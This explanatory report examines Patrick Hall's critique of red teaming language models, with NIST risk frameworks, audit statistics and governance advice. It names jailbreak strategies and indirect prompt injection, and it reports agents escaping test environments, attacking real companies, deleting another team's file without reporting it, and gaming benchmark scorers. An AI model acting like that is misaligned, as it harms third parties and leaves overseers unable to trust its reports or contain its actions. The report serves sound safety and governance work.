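# Patrick Hall on red teaming generative AI and governing language models

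## Patrick Hall's work and what he means by red teaming

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. The US military coined the term, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). In Cold War wargames, some of the country's own forces played the Soviet enemy, which was represented by the colour red. Computer security teams later borrowed the term and the method, breaking into their own organisations' systems to see what a thief or saboteur could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies and governments took up red teaming for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

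Most of that work concerns language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. The text a person gives it is called a prompt. Developers try to prevent harmful output with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or placing a filter between the model and the user. A red teamer tries to write prompts that get past these safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a novel.

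Patrick Hall, who teaches at the George Washington University School of Business, has argued since 2023 that red teaming a language model is necessary but shows little on its own. He wants it used alongside other tests and controls, with named people responsible. He came to the subject early. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared unless they had a background in the military or cybersecurity. The same paper takes a general position similar to Hall's, calling red teaming a small part of the tools that AI safety needs.

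### Career

Hall started at the software company SAS Institute and then led the development of responsible-AI products at H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software. UNC Charlotte's biography, *Patrick Hall*, describes the result as one of the first commercial applications for explaining a model's outputs and reducing its bias. He and Andrew Burt then co-founded BNH.AI, an unusual law firm run jointly by lawyers and data scientists, where Hall was principal scientist. In October 2022, he and Burt presented *Do Deepfakes Discriminate?* at the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. It described one kind of work the firm did, which was checking whether software that detects faked videos works equally well for people of different races.

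Hall's UNC Charlotte biography says he pioneered the auditing and red teaming of generative AI at BNH.AI. People usually supply their own biographies of this sort, and the claim is hard to check because clients seldom publish such work.

The GW School of Business page *Patrick Hall* lists him as teaching assistant professor of decision sciences and the school's Chief AI Officer. He co-founded HallResearch.ai, an advisory and research firm, and is the lead author of *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023), written with James Curtis and Parul Pandey. He is also board president of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, according to the speaker's page for his recent talk *Measuring AI Performance and Risk in the Real World*.

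Much of Hall's influence comes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. He has done research in support of its AI Risk Management Framework, and in 2025 he shared a Department of Commerce Gold Medal. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set up the policies and responsibilities that apply throughout), map (work out where a system will operate and whom it could affect), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). NIST is now revising the framework, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion.

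The Generative AI Profile, which NIST published in 2024 as AI 600-1, applies the same framework to generative AI. It describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions under each of the four functions. Hall worked on it, and in 2023 he told audiences to expect it by the end of that year.

### Audit, assessment and risk

Hall defined his terms in a late 2023 talk, given remotely to an H2O.ai conference in San Francisco. He uses "audit" for a formal, independent exercise that measures whether a system meets a stated standard, and "assessment" for looser testing and validation. People in the field often use both words, as well as "red teaming", for testing of any kind.

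Hall insists on a standard because he doesn't want a company's own data scientists to decide what counts as good enough. In *Risk Management for LLMs*, he warns that they are prone to confirmation bias and groupthink and, like him, have an interest in getting paid. When a client asks him for a bias audit of a generative system, he works from a standard set outside the company, NIST's 2022 guidance on bias in AI. He helped write that guidance and told the audience to discount his recommendation accordingly.

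Hall stopped to define risk as the likelihood that something bad happens multiplied by the cost if it does. Suppose a chatbot makes an error in one conversation out of a thousand, and each error costs $50 to fix. The risk is five cents a conversation. Suppose it also reveals a confidential file once in a million conversations, at a cost of $1 million. That risk is a dollar a conversation, twenty times as much, although a tester might never see it happen. A company therefore learns little from a count of failures until someone has estimated how often each failure will occur in use and what it will cost.

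Hall thinks a risk-based approach can work for generative AI, though he knows some people disagree. He says it will fail if a lender wants a chatbot to talk to customers about regulated credit decisions, but the fault then lies with the proposed use, which has high risk and low business value.

### The RoBERTa audit

BNH.AI advised IQT Labs on an assessment of RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook (now Meta) had published in 2019. IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, and released the assessment in December 2022 (IQT Labs 2022). BNH.AI helped define categories of bias and plan tests for them, and the team searched the AI Incident Database for earlier failures of language models.

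RoBERTa is a component that programmers build into other software, so the team first had to imagine a use for it. In *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Fischer describes the one they chose, in which an analyst wants a list of everyone named in a pile of documents. If the model reliably found English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones, the list would be biased.

The team took 13 English-language novels in which the characters' names were already marked, replaced those names at random with names from another language, and ran the model on the altered text. They repeated this for each language, calculated the model's recall (the share of names it found), and divided that by its recall for English names. According to IQT Labs' *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, they counted a difference as bias only if it broke the four-fifths rule, a threshold that US courts use in discrimination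 cases. If the model found 90% of English names, it would have to find fewer than 72% of the names in another language to count as biased.

The team expected failures but found none for a long time. Names from widely spoken languages passed, as did Finnish and Icelandic names. Then they tried Saisiyat, which is spoken by a small community in Taiwan and was absent from the model's training data, and performance fell below the threshold.

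They proposed that this happened because the model recognises names partly by fragments of spelling. To test this, they attached an unusual Saisiyat fragment to names from other languages, and recall dropped. Attaching "son", a common ending in English surnames, raised it. Someone who knew this could therefore hide a name from the software by adding a few odd characters. The team also had a version of RoBERTa complete a sentence about what a named person was carefully holding, and a second model scored how positive the sentence sounded. Adding the Saisiyat fragment to the names turned the average score negative for almost every language.

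The team showed the favourable part of this result only for the languages it tried and the threshold it picked. IQT Labs points out that other researchers treat much smaller gaps as evidence of bias, and by their criterion RoBERTa might have failed sooner. Fischer notes that the team went through more than a dozen languages before it found the weakness, and that the world has over 7,000. The team had no standard for how many to test.

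The exercise therefore fits Hall's word "assessment" better than "audit", IQT Labs' term for it. IQT Labs also called its staff a red team, but they mostly did model testing, which means running a fixed set of inputs through a model and scoring the outputs. They acted as adversaries only once they began building name endings to make the model fail.

Hall probably played a small part in it. Fischer reports that Burt "with his co-founder" gave input on the bias research. Hall also says that he may have carried out the first commercial red teaming of a language model, some years before 2023, on a system based on RoBERTa. No published account connects that work to the bias research. Hall describes a commercial system and does not name the client, whereas IQT Labs examined the bare model and published its findings.

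### Two official definitions

Hall uses NIST's definition of red teaming, which describes a role-playing exercise in which people examine a problem from an adversary's point of view. Because the definition depends on the tester's perspective, it would cover a general planning a defence as well as a student typing at a chatbot. It doesn't specify what the tester should look for or how much testing is enough.

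The US government adopted a different definition just before Hall's talk. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort" to find flaws and weak points in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. These flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the testing.

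The two definitions overlap but are not the same. A volunteer who casually provokes a chatbot for an hour is red teaming by the role-playing definition, but hardly by the order's, because the testing is unstructured. A careful check of whether a model gives worse answers to ordinary questions in Spanish could count under the order even though nobody plays an enemy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly observed at the time that the order's definition went beyond security and did not strictly require an attack. For cybersecurity, NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions, a definition few chatbot exercises would meet.

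The order also gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming and a generative AI companion to its framework, which became the Generative AI Profile. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The order's definition of red teaming no longer has official force, though people still cite it.

### Hall's complaint about the term

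Even with these definitions in circulation, Hall told his audience that he still had no idea what people meant by red teaming AI. He had helped compile NIST's glossary of the field, which has 511 terms, 218 of them with two or more definitions. Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), who compiled it with him, write in *The Language of Trustworthy AI* that they wanted to show readers how many meanings were in use, not to declare a single meaning for each term.

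During questions, an audience member noted that the government had just told companies to do red teaming, and asked how to start defining it and whether it differed from what Hall was recommending. Hall agreed that what the law, NIST and a company's own policies say matters, and said that both the executive order and NIST offer good definitions. But he did not think they captured what practitioners mean by the term, and he doubted that practitioners were clear about it themselves, because much of the work happens in private and the practice is so new that nobody quite knows yet what it is. He added that anyone who takes red teaming to mean only trying out prompts may be leaving a lot of risk unexamined.

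His answer is weak in that it offers no definition of his own, but it describes well how people were using the word. Axios reported the same week, in *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), that in AI the term had stretched to cover any programme that lets users look for prompts that produce bad outputs. A few months later, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that significant questions remained about what the practice "precisely" means and what role it could play in regulation. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, call its meaning fuzzy and say its relation to similar practices, such as paying outsiders to report bugs, is still unsettled.

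They also support Hall's point about secrecy. Outside researchers get little chance to study commercial red teams, and non-disclosure agreements may prevent the employees who do the work from speaking about it. Most of what the public knows comes from the companies' promotional material.

Some of those companies have since become a little more open. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI chooses outside testers, what access it gives them and how they record what they find. The paper still uses "red teaming" broadly, to cover people writing prompts by hand, AI models generating attacks automatically, and mixtures of the two, whether the testers are employees or outsiders.

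Hall's criticism applies to a narrower kind of red teaming. When he says that red teaming shows little, he has in mind a person trying to trick a model through a chat window, who cannot produce enough data to find rare failures. In the same talk, he recommends what he presents as a better method, having one language model write large numbers of random prompts to test another. OpenAI counts this kind of automated prompting as red teaming, at least when the prompts imitate an attacker. Someone who accepts the wider definition can therefore agree with everything Hall says about manual testing and still think he underrates red teaming.

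## What red teaming a language model can and cannot show

### The small-sample argument

Hall says companies need to keep trying to trick their chatbots, because it gives them a sense of the worst a system might do. But he objects that looking for rare failures is what statisticians call anomaly detection, which takes more data than one person can type.

He gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 2,000, and a tester tries 200 prompts, each drawn independently from the kind its users write. The chance that the tester sees no dangerous answers is (1,999/2,000)^200, or about 90%. If the public sends the chatbot 100,000 prompts a day, it will give about 50 dangerous answers daily.

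With 6,000 prompts, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5%. The same calculation also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when *n* independent trials produce no failures. The 95% bound is the rate *p* at which that result would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and *p* is roughly 3/*n*. For 200 prompts with no failures, the bound is 1.5%, or one failure in 67. At that rate, a company handling 100,000 prompts a day would see about 1,500 failures daily.

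Even this overstates what testing by hand can show, because one person's prompts are seldom independent. Someone who rewords the same trick forty times learns mostly how the model responds to that trick.

Hall's formula multiplies the likelihood of a failure by its cost. A session of this kind can uncover a costly failure but provides almost no evidence of how likely it is. The cost is also hard to estimate. Hall and Atherton (2024) say that their *Generative AI Risk Management Resources*, an online collection of working tables for companies, still lacks, among other things, a method for estimating monetary losses from red-teaming results.

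### Attackers do not sample at random

The arithmetic assumes that the tester draws prompts the way users do, but a good red teamer chooses prompts likely to expose flaws. The strategies Hall and Atherton list include inventing a respectable reason for a bad request, wearing down the safeguards in a very long session, and steering towards obscure subjects on which the model has had little training. Suppose the dangerous answers in the invented case all concern children's doses of one medicine. A pharmacist who suspected this could find the flaw in ten minutes, while 200 random prompts would probably miss it. The RoBERTa team likewise had to search for its Saisiyat names, because a random sample of the world's names would have been very unlikely to include them.

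The pharmacist's results are hard to use for anything else, though. If six of ten prompts produce a dangerous answer, it doesn't follow that 60% of users will get one, or even 1%. In their note on how to use the catalogue, Hall and Atherton say red teaming can measure the risk that expert adversaries manipulate a system, and the risks that users may meet "under worst-case or anomalous scenarios". Neither is the risk in ordinary use, and for high-risk systems they want field testing as well.

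When the danger is a deliberate attack, the failure rate on ordinary prompts hardly matters. Like a red team, a real attacker looks for weak spots. The attacker can also keep trying and may post a method online once it works. The company needs to know how much skill and effort an attack takes, and a red team is a sensible way to find out. Hall's statistical point is therefore much stronger for accidents than for attacks, a distinction he doesn't draw when he makes the point.

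A tester can also get past a safeguard without causing harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Hall and Atherton advise testers to ask what information the model adds to what a person could find without it. They note that this may require weapons experts, so a volunteer who gets a chatbot to discuss nerve agents may be unable to tell whether the answer adds anything.

### Random prompts and chaos testing

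Hall's remedy is to have another model write random prompts. He takes the idea from chaos testing, an older practice in which engineers deliberately break parts of a system and watch what happens. His examples are pulling the plug on a rack of servers, turning off the air conditioning and typing to a chatbot in a made-up language. Hall and Atherton list the language-model version as a "random attack" and recommend it for finding risks that nobody foresaw.

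A program can solve the problem of quantity by sending 6,000 prompts in an afternoon, but there is no neutral way to draw a sentence at random. Random letters are gibberish, and a model told to write random questions tends to produce tidy ones on common subjects. Real users misspell words, paste in half a contract and change the subject. The 3/*n* rule therefore limits only the failure rate on generated prompts, which may be far from the failure rate in use.

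Tests are better when they start from real work. OpenAI compared two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and Sol, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding tool. Astra was flagged roughly half as often as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour. If a sample of that size turned up no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 18,000. However, an AI company's staff are unusual users. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, a limitation called evaluation awareness.

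Grading 6,000 answers at a minute each takes 100 hours, so developers often use another model to do it. If that model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the 6,000 prompts in the invented case would yield about three dangerous answers and 60 false alarms. As dangerous answers become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the answers flagged.

Recent work on cheating by AI agents suggests that this is a serious problem. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Reward hacking is when an agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating its intent. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. NIST had people confirm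 every case of successful cheating that its transcript-reading tool found. This removes false alarms, but NIST acknowledges that the tool may have missed other cases.

Published rates differ widely as a result. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a post for the security company Dreadnode, compares three audits of cheating on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs, a second group found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and did not all use the same denominator. The models in Kouremetis's audit passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so the 37.1% would be about 15% as a share of all attempts. A company that reads "our model cheats in 0.3% of cases" has to ask what counted as a case and who ran the audit.

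### Gray Swan's tracker

At the start of December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

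| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

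The benchmark is model testing in this report's terms, since nobody plays an adversary, so it is good evidence for Hall's view that trying out prompts leaves risk unexamined. The agents cheated on everyday jobs without anyone tricking them, and a red teamer at a chat window would have had no chance to see this.

But the sample is small by the standard of Hall's argument. Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats make at least 125 runs, and a model that cheated once in 125 would score 0.8%. A buyer also learns less from five runs of one scenario than from runs of five different scenarios. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The figures easily separate Grok 4.7 from GPT-6.2 Astra, but they can't rank the two OpenAI models in the table. A test this small would also probably miss a form of cheating that occurs once in 2,000 tasks.

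Gray Swan collects far more data through its public red-teaming contests, in which people compete for prizes by attacking anonymous models. The latest ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. In that contest alone, 4,508 people apparently sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Contests with thousands of participants can therefore generate enough data, though Hall was right that one person typing prompts can't.

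Their results also show that some attackers succeed far more often than others. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every message had had the same 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent 200 would have succeeded at least once. Many of those who broke nothing may have given up early, but skill surely explains part of the gap. A company that hired three of these people at random would have a fair chance of hiring three who find nothing, and might conclude that its model was safe.

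A low success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. On Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, a single attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra had a 1.4% chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, which they are not quite, someone who made 50 would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A good score on one hazard also does not carry over to others. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were middling on cheating but among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read.

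Faisal adds that Gray Swan funds its own public tests, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Hall's warning about people with a financial interest applies here too, though publishing each model's data makes favouritism easier to catch.

One piece of Hall's 2023 advice is now out of date. He told his audience that they would be wasting money if they hired him to manage risks such as AI systems acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, and that misuse for disinformation, over-reliance, privacy violations and plain errors were more realistic risks. He was talking about the chatbots of the day. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000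 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A company that deploys agents now has to test for this kind of behaviour, and typing clever prompts into a chat window is a poor way to do so.

### What prompts do not reach

Hall would begin with the suppliers. A generative AI system depends on far more outside companies than an older machine-learning model does, and he remarks that with third parties "you just don't really know what they're up to". A supplier may have collected personal data unlawfully, or a political crisis may cut off the people who label data or moderate content. No prompt will reveal either problem. Hall and Atherton suggest that red teaming may be less efficient for such risks than ordinary purchasing controls, careful contract review and vendor monitoring.

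Prompts can also expose some security weaknesses, but Hall reminds companies of what he calls the boring basics, such as data breaches and compromised software components. An attacker could steal a database of conversations, for example, without ever prompting the chatbot.

People also use these systems in ways that a tester may not reproduce, such as relying on them too much or letting a program designed to write text make decisions. Hall says that many of the failures he showed his audience arose in very long sessions, and asks why anyone would need a three-week chat with a chatbot. An hour-long test can't show how a model behaves in the third week of a chat. When the model is one step in a process that ends in a number or a yes or no, he recommends testing the final result, because the methods for that are older and more standardised.

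These objections apply to red teaming that consists of typing prompts, but less clearly to red teaming as the larger companies practise it. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team examines whole products. In one product, the team found an outdated video-processing component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems, the kind of mundane flaw that Hall worries people will overlook.

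They also reject the idea that red teaming should produce failure rates. Benchmarks do that, they say, for harms somebody has already thought to measure, whereas a red team can find new kinds of harm and work out what they mean in a particular product. They agree with Hall that automation helps cover more ground, but they think people remain essential, for instance to judge how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. Their point about finding new kinds of harm is a good answer to the small-sample argument, because one example is enough to prove that a kind of failure exists. It doesn't help a company that found no failures and wants to know how much confidence that result justifies.

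OpenAI makes a similar case for outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outsiders bring expertise the company lacks, find risks its staff did not expect, and give a more independent view. They cite the voice version of GPT-4o, which testers found occasionally started speaking in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody could have written a benchmark for that failure without first imagining it, but once testers had heard it, OpenAI could measure how often it happened.

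### Public contests and "security theater"

Companies and governments have also invited the public to test language models. In August 2023, 2,244 people at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas had 50 minutes each to try to make eight models fail at 21 set tasks, such as keeping a credit card number secret. Storchan, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* that the participants held more than 17,000 conversations, and that the judges accepted about 15% of them as successful attacks.

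The conversations were spread over eight models and 21 tasks, which comes to about 100 for each combination, so a flaw that appears once in 2,000 conversations would usually have escaped notice. The contestants were also trying to score points, so the 15% is not a failure rate for the public. The more useful finding was that many successful prompts looked much like ordinary ones that someone with no bad intentions could write, such as a request for fiction or a question with a false assumption built in.

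Hall and Atherton cite Storchan and colleagues among the sources for their own catalogue of attacks, so they evidently found something in the exercise useful. In his talk, Hall tells companies that the most important test is what their users experience, and that they learn more when they ask in a structured way. He suggests organised events such as hackathons and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), among other methods.

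Feffer and colleagues are harsher, though they accept that red teaming can be valuable and that companies may do it well in private. They write that offering it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of precaution that reassures people without protecting them much. They object to what people claim for red teaming, and a contest becomes theatre only if a company later cites it as proof that its model is safe. By Hall's arithmetic, it could not be proof, because a model may withstand a weekend of attacks and still fail thousands of users a year.

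A contest can be worth holding for other reasons. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), by researchers at the institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, treats public events partly as a way for people outside the industry to learn how these systems fail and have a say in what counts as harm. A retired teacher who spends 50 minutes getting a chatbot to invent a historical event adds almost nothing to the statistics, but will probably check its answers afterward.

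## How Hall fits red teaming into risk management and governance

Hall wants a company to decide how risky a system is before it decides how to test it. He and Daniel Atherton set out a procedure for this in their 2024 repository, which also contains their catalogue of attacks. The company describes the harms a system could cause, scores them, uses the scores to assign a risk tier, and then chooses tests and controls to match. Hall and Atherton adapted the scoring scales from a 2012 NIST guide to assessing computer security risks.

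### From possible harms to a risk tier

They sort harms into five groups: harm to the company's operations, its assets, individuals, other organisations and the nation. They also suggest plain questions to start the discussion, such as how likely someone is to enter sensitive data into the system and what would happen if they did.

The company then scores the impact and likelihood of an incident, each from very low to very high. A moderate impact is serious, such as a significant financial loss or an injury that isn't life-threatening. A high impact is severe or catastrophic and may include deaths. Likelihood depends mainly on how often the company expects an incident. Less than once a decade is very low, less than once a year is low, one to ten times a year is moderate, ten to a hundred times a year is high, and anything more is very high. The two scores together determine a tier, with Tier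 1 the most serious.

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| High | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderate | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Low | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 |
| Very low | Tier 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |

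Suppose a bank builds a chatbot to answer customers' questions about credit. The bank fears that the chatbot will misstate why customers were refused loans, which could cost them money and expose the bank to penalties, so it scores the impact as high. If the bank expects five such incidents a year, the likelihood is moderate and the chatbot falls in Tier 3. If it expects 30, the likelihood is high and the chatbot falls in Tier 2.

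The result depends on what the bank counts as an incident, which Hall and Atherton leave open. If every false reply counts, the bank may have hundreds of incidents a year, but most will do limited harm, which gives Tier 4. If only a regulator's penalty counts, the impact is high, but the bank may expect one every five years, which also gives Tier 4. A bank that wanted a low score could honestly use either definition.

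Hall defines risk as likelihood multiplied by cost, but the tiers in the matrix don't strictly follow that product. Hall and Atherton score the five levels of likelihood and of impact as 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10. A very likely incident of low impact and an unlikely one of very high impact both score 20, yet the first is in Tier 4 and the second in Tier 3. The extra weight on severe harm is reasonable, because a company can survive many small losses more easily than a single enormous one.

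Red teaming can contribute little to the likelihood score. A chatbot that receives 100,000 prompts a day receives 36.5 million a year, so a failure that occurs once in 365,000 prompts will happen 100 times a year. By the 3/*n* rule, the bank would need to test about 11 million representative prompts without a failure to show that the likelihood is no worse than moderate. In practice, it will have to rely on complaints, logs, judgement and other companies' experience.

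### Matching tests to risk

Hall and Atherton then switch from five tiers to three levels of risk, each with an example plan. A company applies the plan for its own level and the plans for any lower levels.

| Risk level | Tests | Some of the controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Model testing | A named owner, rules on acceptable use, no anonymous use, no important decisions left to the system |
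| Medium | Model testing and red teaming | Monitoring, an incident response plan, session limits, an outside audit |
| High | Model testing, red teaming, and structured experiments with human feedback | A fast way to shut down, no use by minors, no internet access, no regulated dealings |

A program can run most benchmarks, but red teaming and experiments with users need people. Benchmarks therefore suit systems that don't justify much staff time.

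They never say how the tiers correspond to the levels. The natural reading is that Tiers 4 and 5 are low risk, Tier 3 is medium, and Tiers 1 and 2 are high. On that reading, the bank's chatbot would need red teaming in Tier 3, and structured experiments as well in Tier 2. The high-risk controls in Tier 2 would also bar it from regulated dealings, so the bank could no longer use it to discuss credit decisions. The bank can only guess whether there will be eight incidents a year or twelve, but that difference could determine whether it can offer the chatbot.

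A low score given by mistake is more dangerous. The system then gets only model testing, although Hall and Atherton warn that benchmark results "cannot be dispositive" about real-world risk. Monitoring and user feedback also start at the medium level, so the company may not learn of its mistake until somebody complains publicly. Hall and Atherton offer these plans as examples and expect companies to adapt them. A short red-teaming session before the scoring would be a sensible change, since a single bad answer can show that the company has underestimated the possible harm.

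The lack of a method for turning test results into expected losses, which they admit, makes the scores hard to correct later. This gap affects model testing, user feedback and experiments as well as red teaming. If the bank's red team extracts false loan advice in 12 of 300 attempts, the bank has no rule for deciding whether to raise the likelihood from moderate to high, or for estimating what the failures would cost. Two competent risk managers could choose different tiers from the same results.

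### Controls and suppliers

The controls Hall recommends in his 2023 talk are mostly simple. He wants companies to tell users clearly how to use a system and give them a way to report bad experiences. He also wants an off switch. He warns that this is harder than it sounds, because the manager with the authority to stop a system may be on a different continent from the engineer who knows how. An incident response plan should set out in advance who makes decisions and who carries them out. Hall and Atherton add that the company should rehearse the plan and update it after each incident.

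Hall suggests restarting a chat after a day or even an hour, so that conversations don't run for weeks. This would hardly affect a customer-service chatbot, but it would stop an agent from finishing a programming job that takes all day. Hall also thinks anonymous use is usually a bad idea. He doesn't explain why, but a company would struggle to block people who abuse its system without knowing who they are. He advises against making chatbots seem human because people have been falling in love with them since 1966.

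Hall's strictest advice is to do nothing with generative AI that involves minors. He bases this on services he had seen on Instagram that generate sexual images of children. That is a strong argument for restricting what a system can produce, but a weaker one for stopping a 16-year-old from using an AI homework tutor.

In the talk, Hall presents the off switch as basic equipment, whereas the repository introduces fast shutdown only in the high-risk plan. The talk gives better advice, because a company may discover that a system is high-risk only when it fails, and the switch should already be in place by then.

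The medium-risk plan lists no red-teaming prompts for supplier risks. Hall and Atherton rely instead on contract review, which covers terms such as security requirements, content ownership, liability, and how the supplier must respond to an incident. A red team might discover that a supplier's model leaks personal data, but red teaming can't give the company a right to be told about a breach or to recover its losses.

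Events in 2026 supported Hall's concern about suppliers, in a setting he hadn't discussed. Some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built the evaluations in all four cases, and that the instructions described the test to Claude as a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

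In this case the supplier was a tester, and adversarial testing caused the damage. Anthropic believed it had cut off internet access, which is one of Hall and Atherton's high-risk controls. A better contract might have made clear who was responsible for checking the connection, but someone would still have had to check it. Red teaming is useful here in a way the scoring procedure doesn't show, because a red team can try to get past a control before the company relies on it.

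### Learning from past failures

Hall mainly uses past incidents to decide which risks deserve attention. He told his audience that past behaviour is the best indicator of future behaviour, and that the AI Incident Database had more than doubled from about 250 incidents since the release of ChatGPT. Even the low-risk plan includes consulting such collections, so every system should get at least this much scrutiny.

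Hall's favourite example is a series of chatbots that failed in similar ways. Microsoft's Tay, released in 2016, became notorious for offensive posts. Hall sees repeats of Tay in Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot, and Neuro-sama, an AI character that performs on live video. He says the incidents involved similar toxic content and privacy violations, and that the designers had even given the chatbots a similar human-like look. He doubts that the later teams tried hard enough to learn from the earlier failures.

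In 2024, in The AI Fundamentalists' podcast episode *Exploring the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (RMF) with Patrick Hall*, Hall added a more ordinary case, McDonald's use of AI to take drive-through orders. A client had told him that the company was closing the programme, but he hadn't been able to verify this. The database had recorded many dissatisfied customers, though, and he found it striking that AI could fail at a task with a short menu and few possible replies. A company planning a chatbot for a narrow purpose therefore can't assume that errors will be rare.

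Incident records are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. They leave out conversations that went well and failures that nobody reported. If the number of entries doubles, systems may have become worse, or more people may be using them and more journalists writing about them. The bank can learn from the database that chatbots invent policies or insult customers, but not whether to expect five incidents a year or 30. The records also give little warning of kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

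### Who answers for a failure

Scores and controls have little effect if nobody has to act on them. In the 2024 interview, Hall says "you don't have real governance unless someone is blamed when things go wrong". He criticizes Google's "blame free culture" and says a company with such a culture can talk about governance, and use it in its marketing, without having any. In his exams, he asks who is responsible if everyone is, and the answer he wants is no one.

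Hall cares about paperwork that many engineers dislike. He thinks people should sign the documentation for their models so that others know whom to call when a model fails. Hall and Atherton require a named owner for each system and each supplier relationship, even in the low-risk plan. Hall doesn't expect NIST's voluntary framework to bring about this change by itself, and thinks it will take enforcement by regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission.

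He is just as suspicious of companies that vouch for their own products. He says that almost everyone who claims their AI is responsible also wants to sell it, which people in other fields would call a conflict of interest. He prefers NIST's guidance because the agency has no profit motive and has to deal with public comments, a process he describes as long, boring phone calls.

The same objection applies to Hall. His *Curriculum vitae* lists auditing work for consumer finance, Big Tech and fintech, as well as training for corporate staff. He and Atherton refer companies that want commercial support with the repository to HallResearch.ai. He also praises NIST, which gives him research grants, as he tells the interviewers. He is open about all this, including his own interest in getting paid, so a client can give his advice less weight, but disclosure doesn't make the advice independent.

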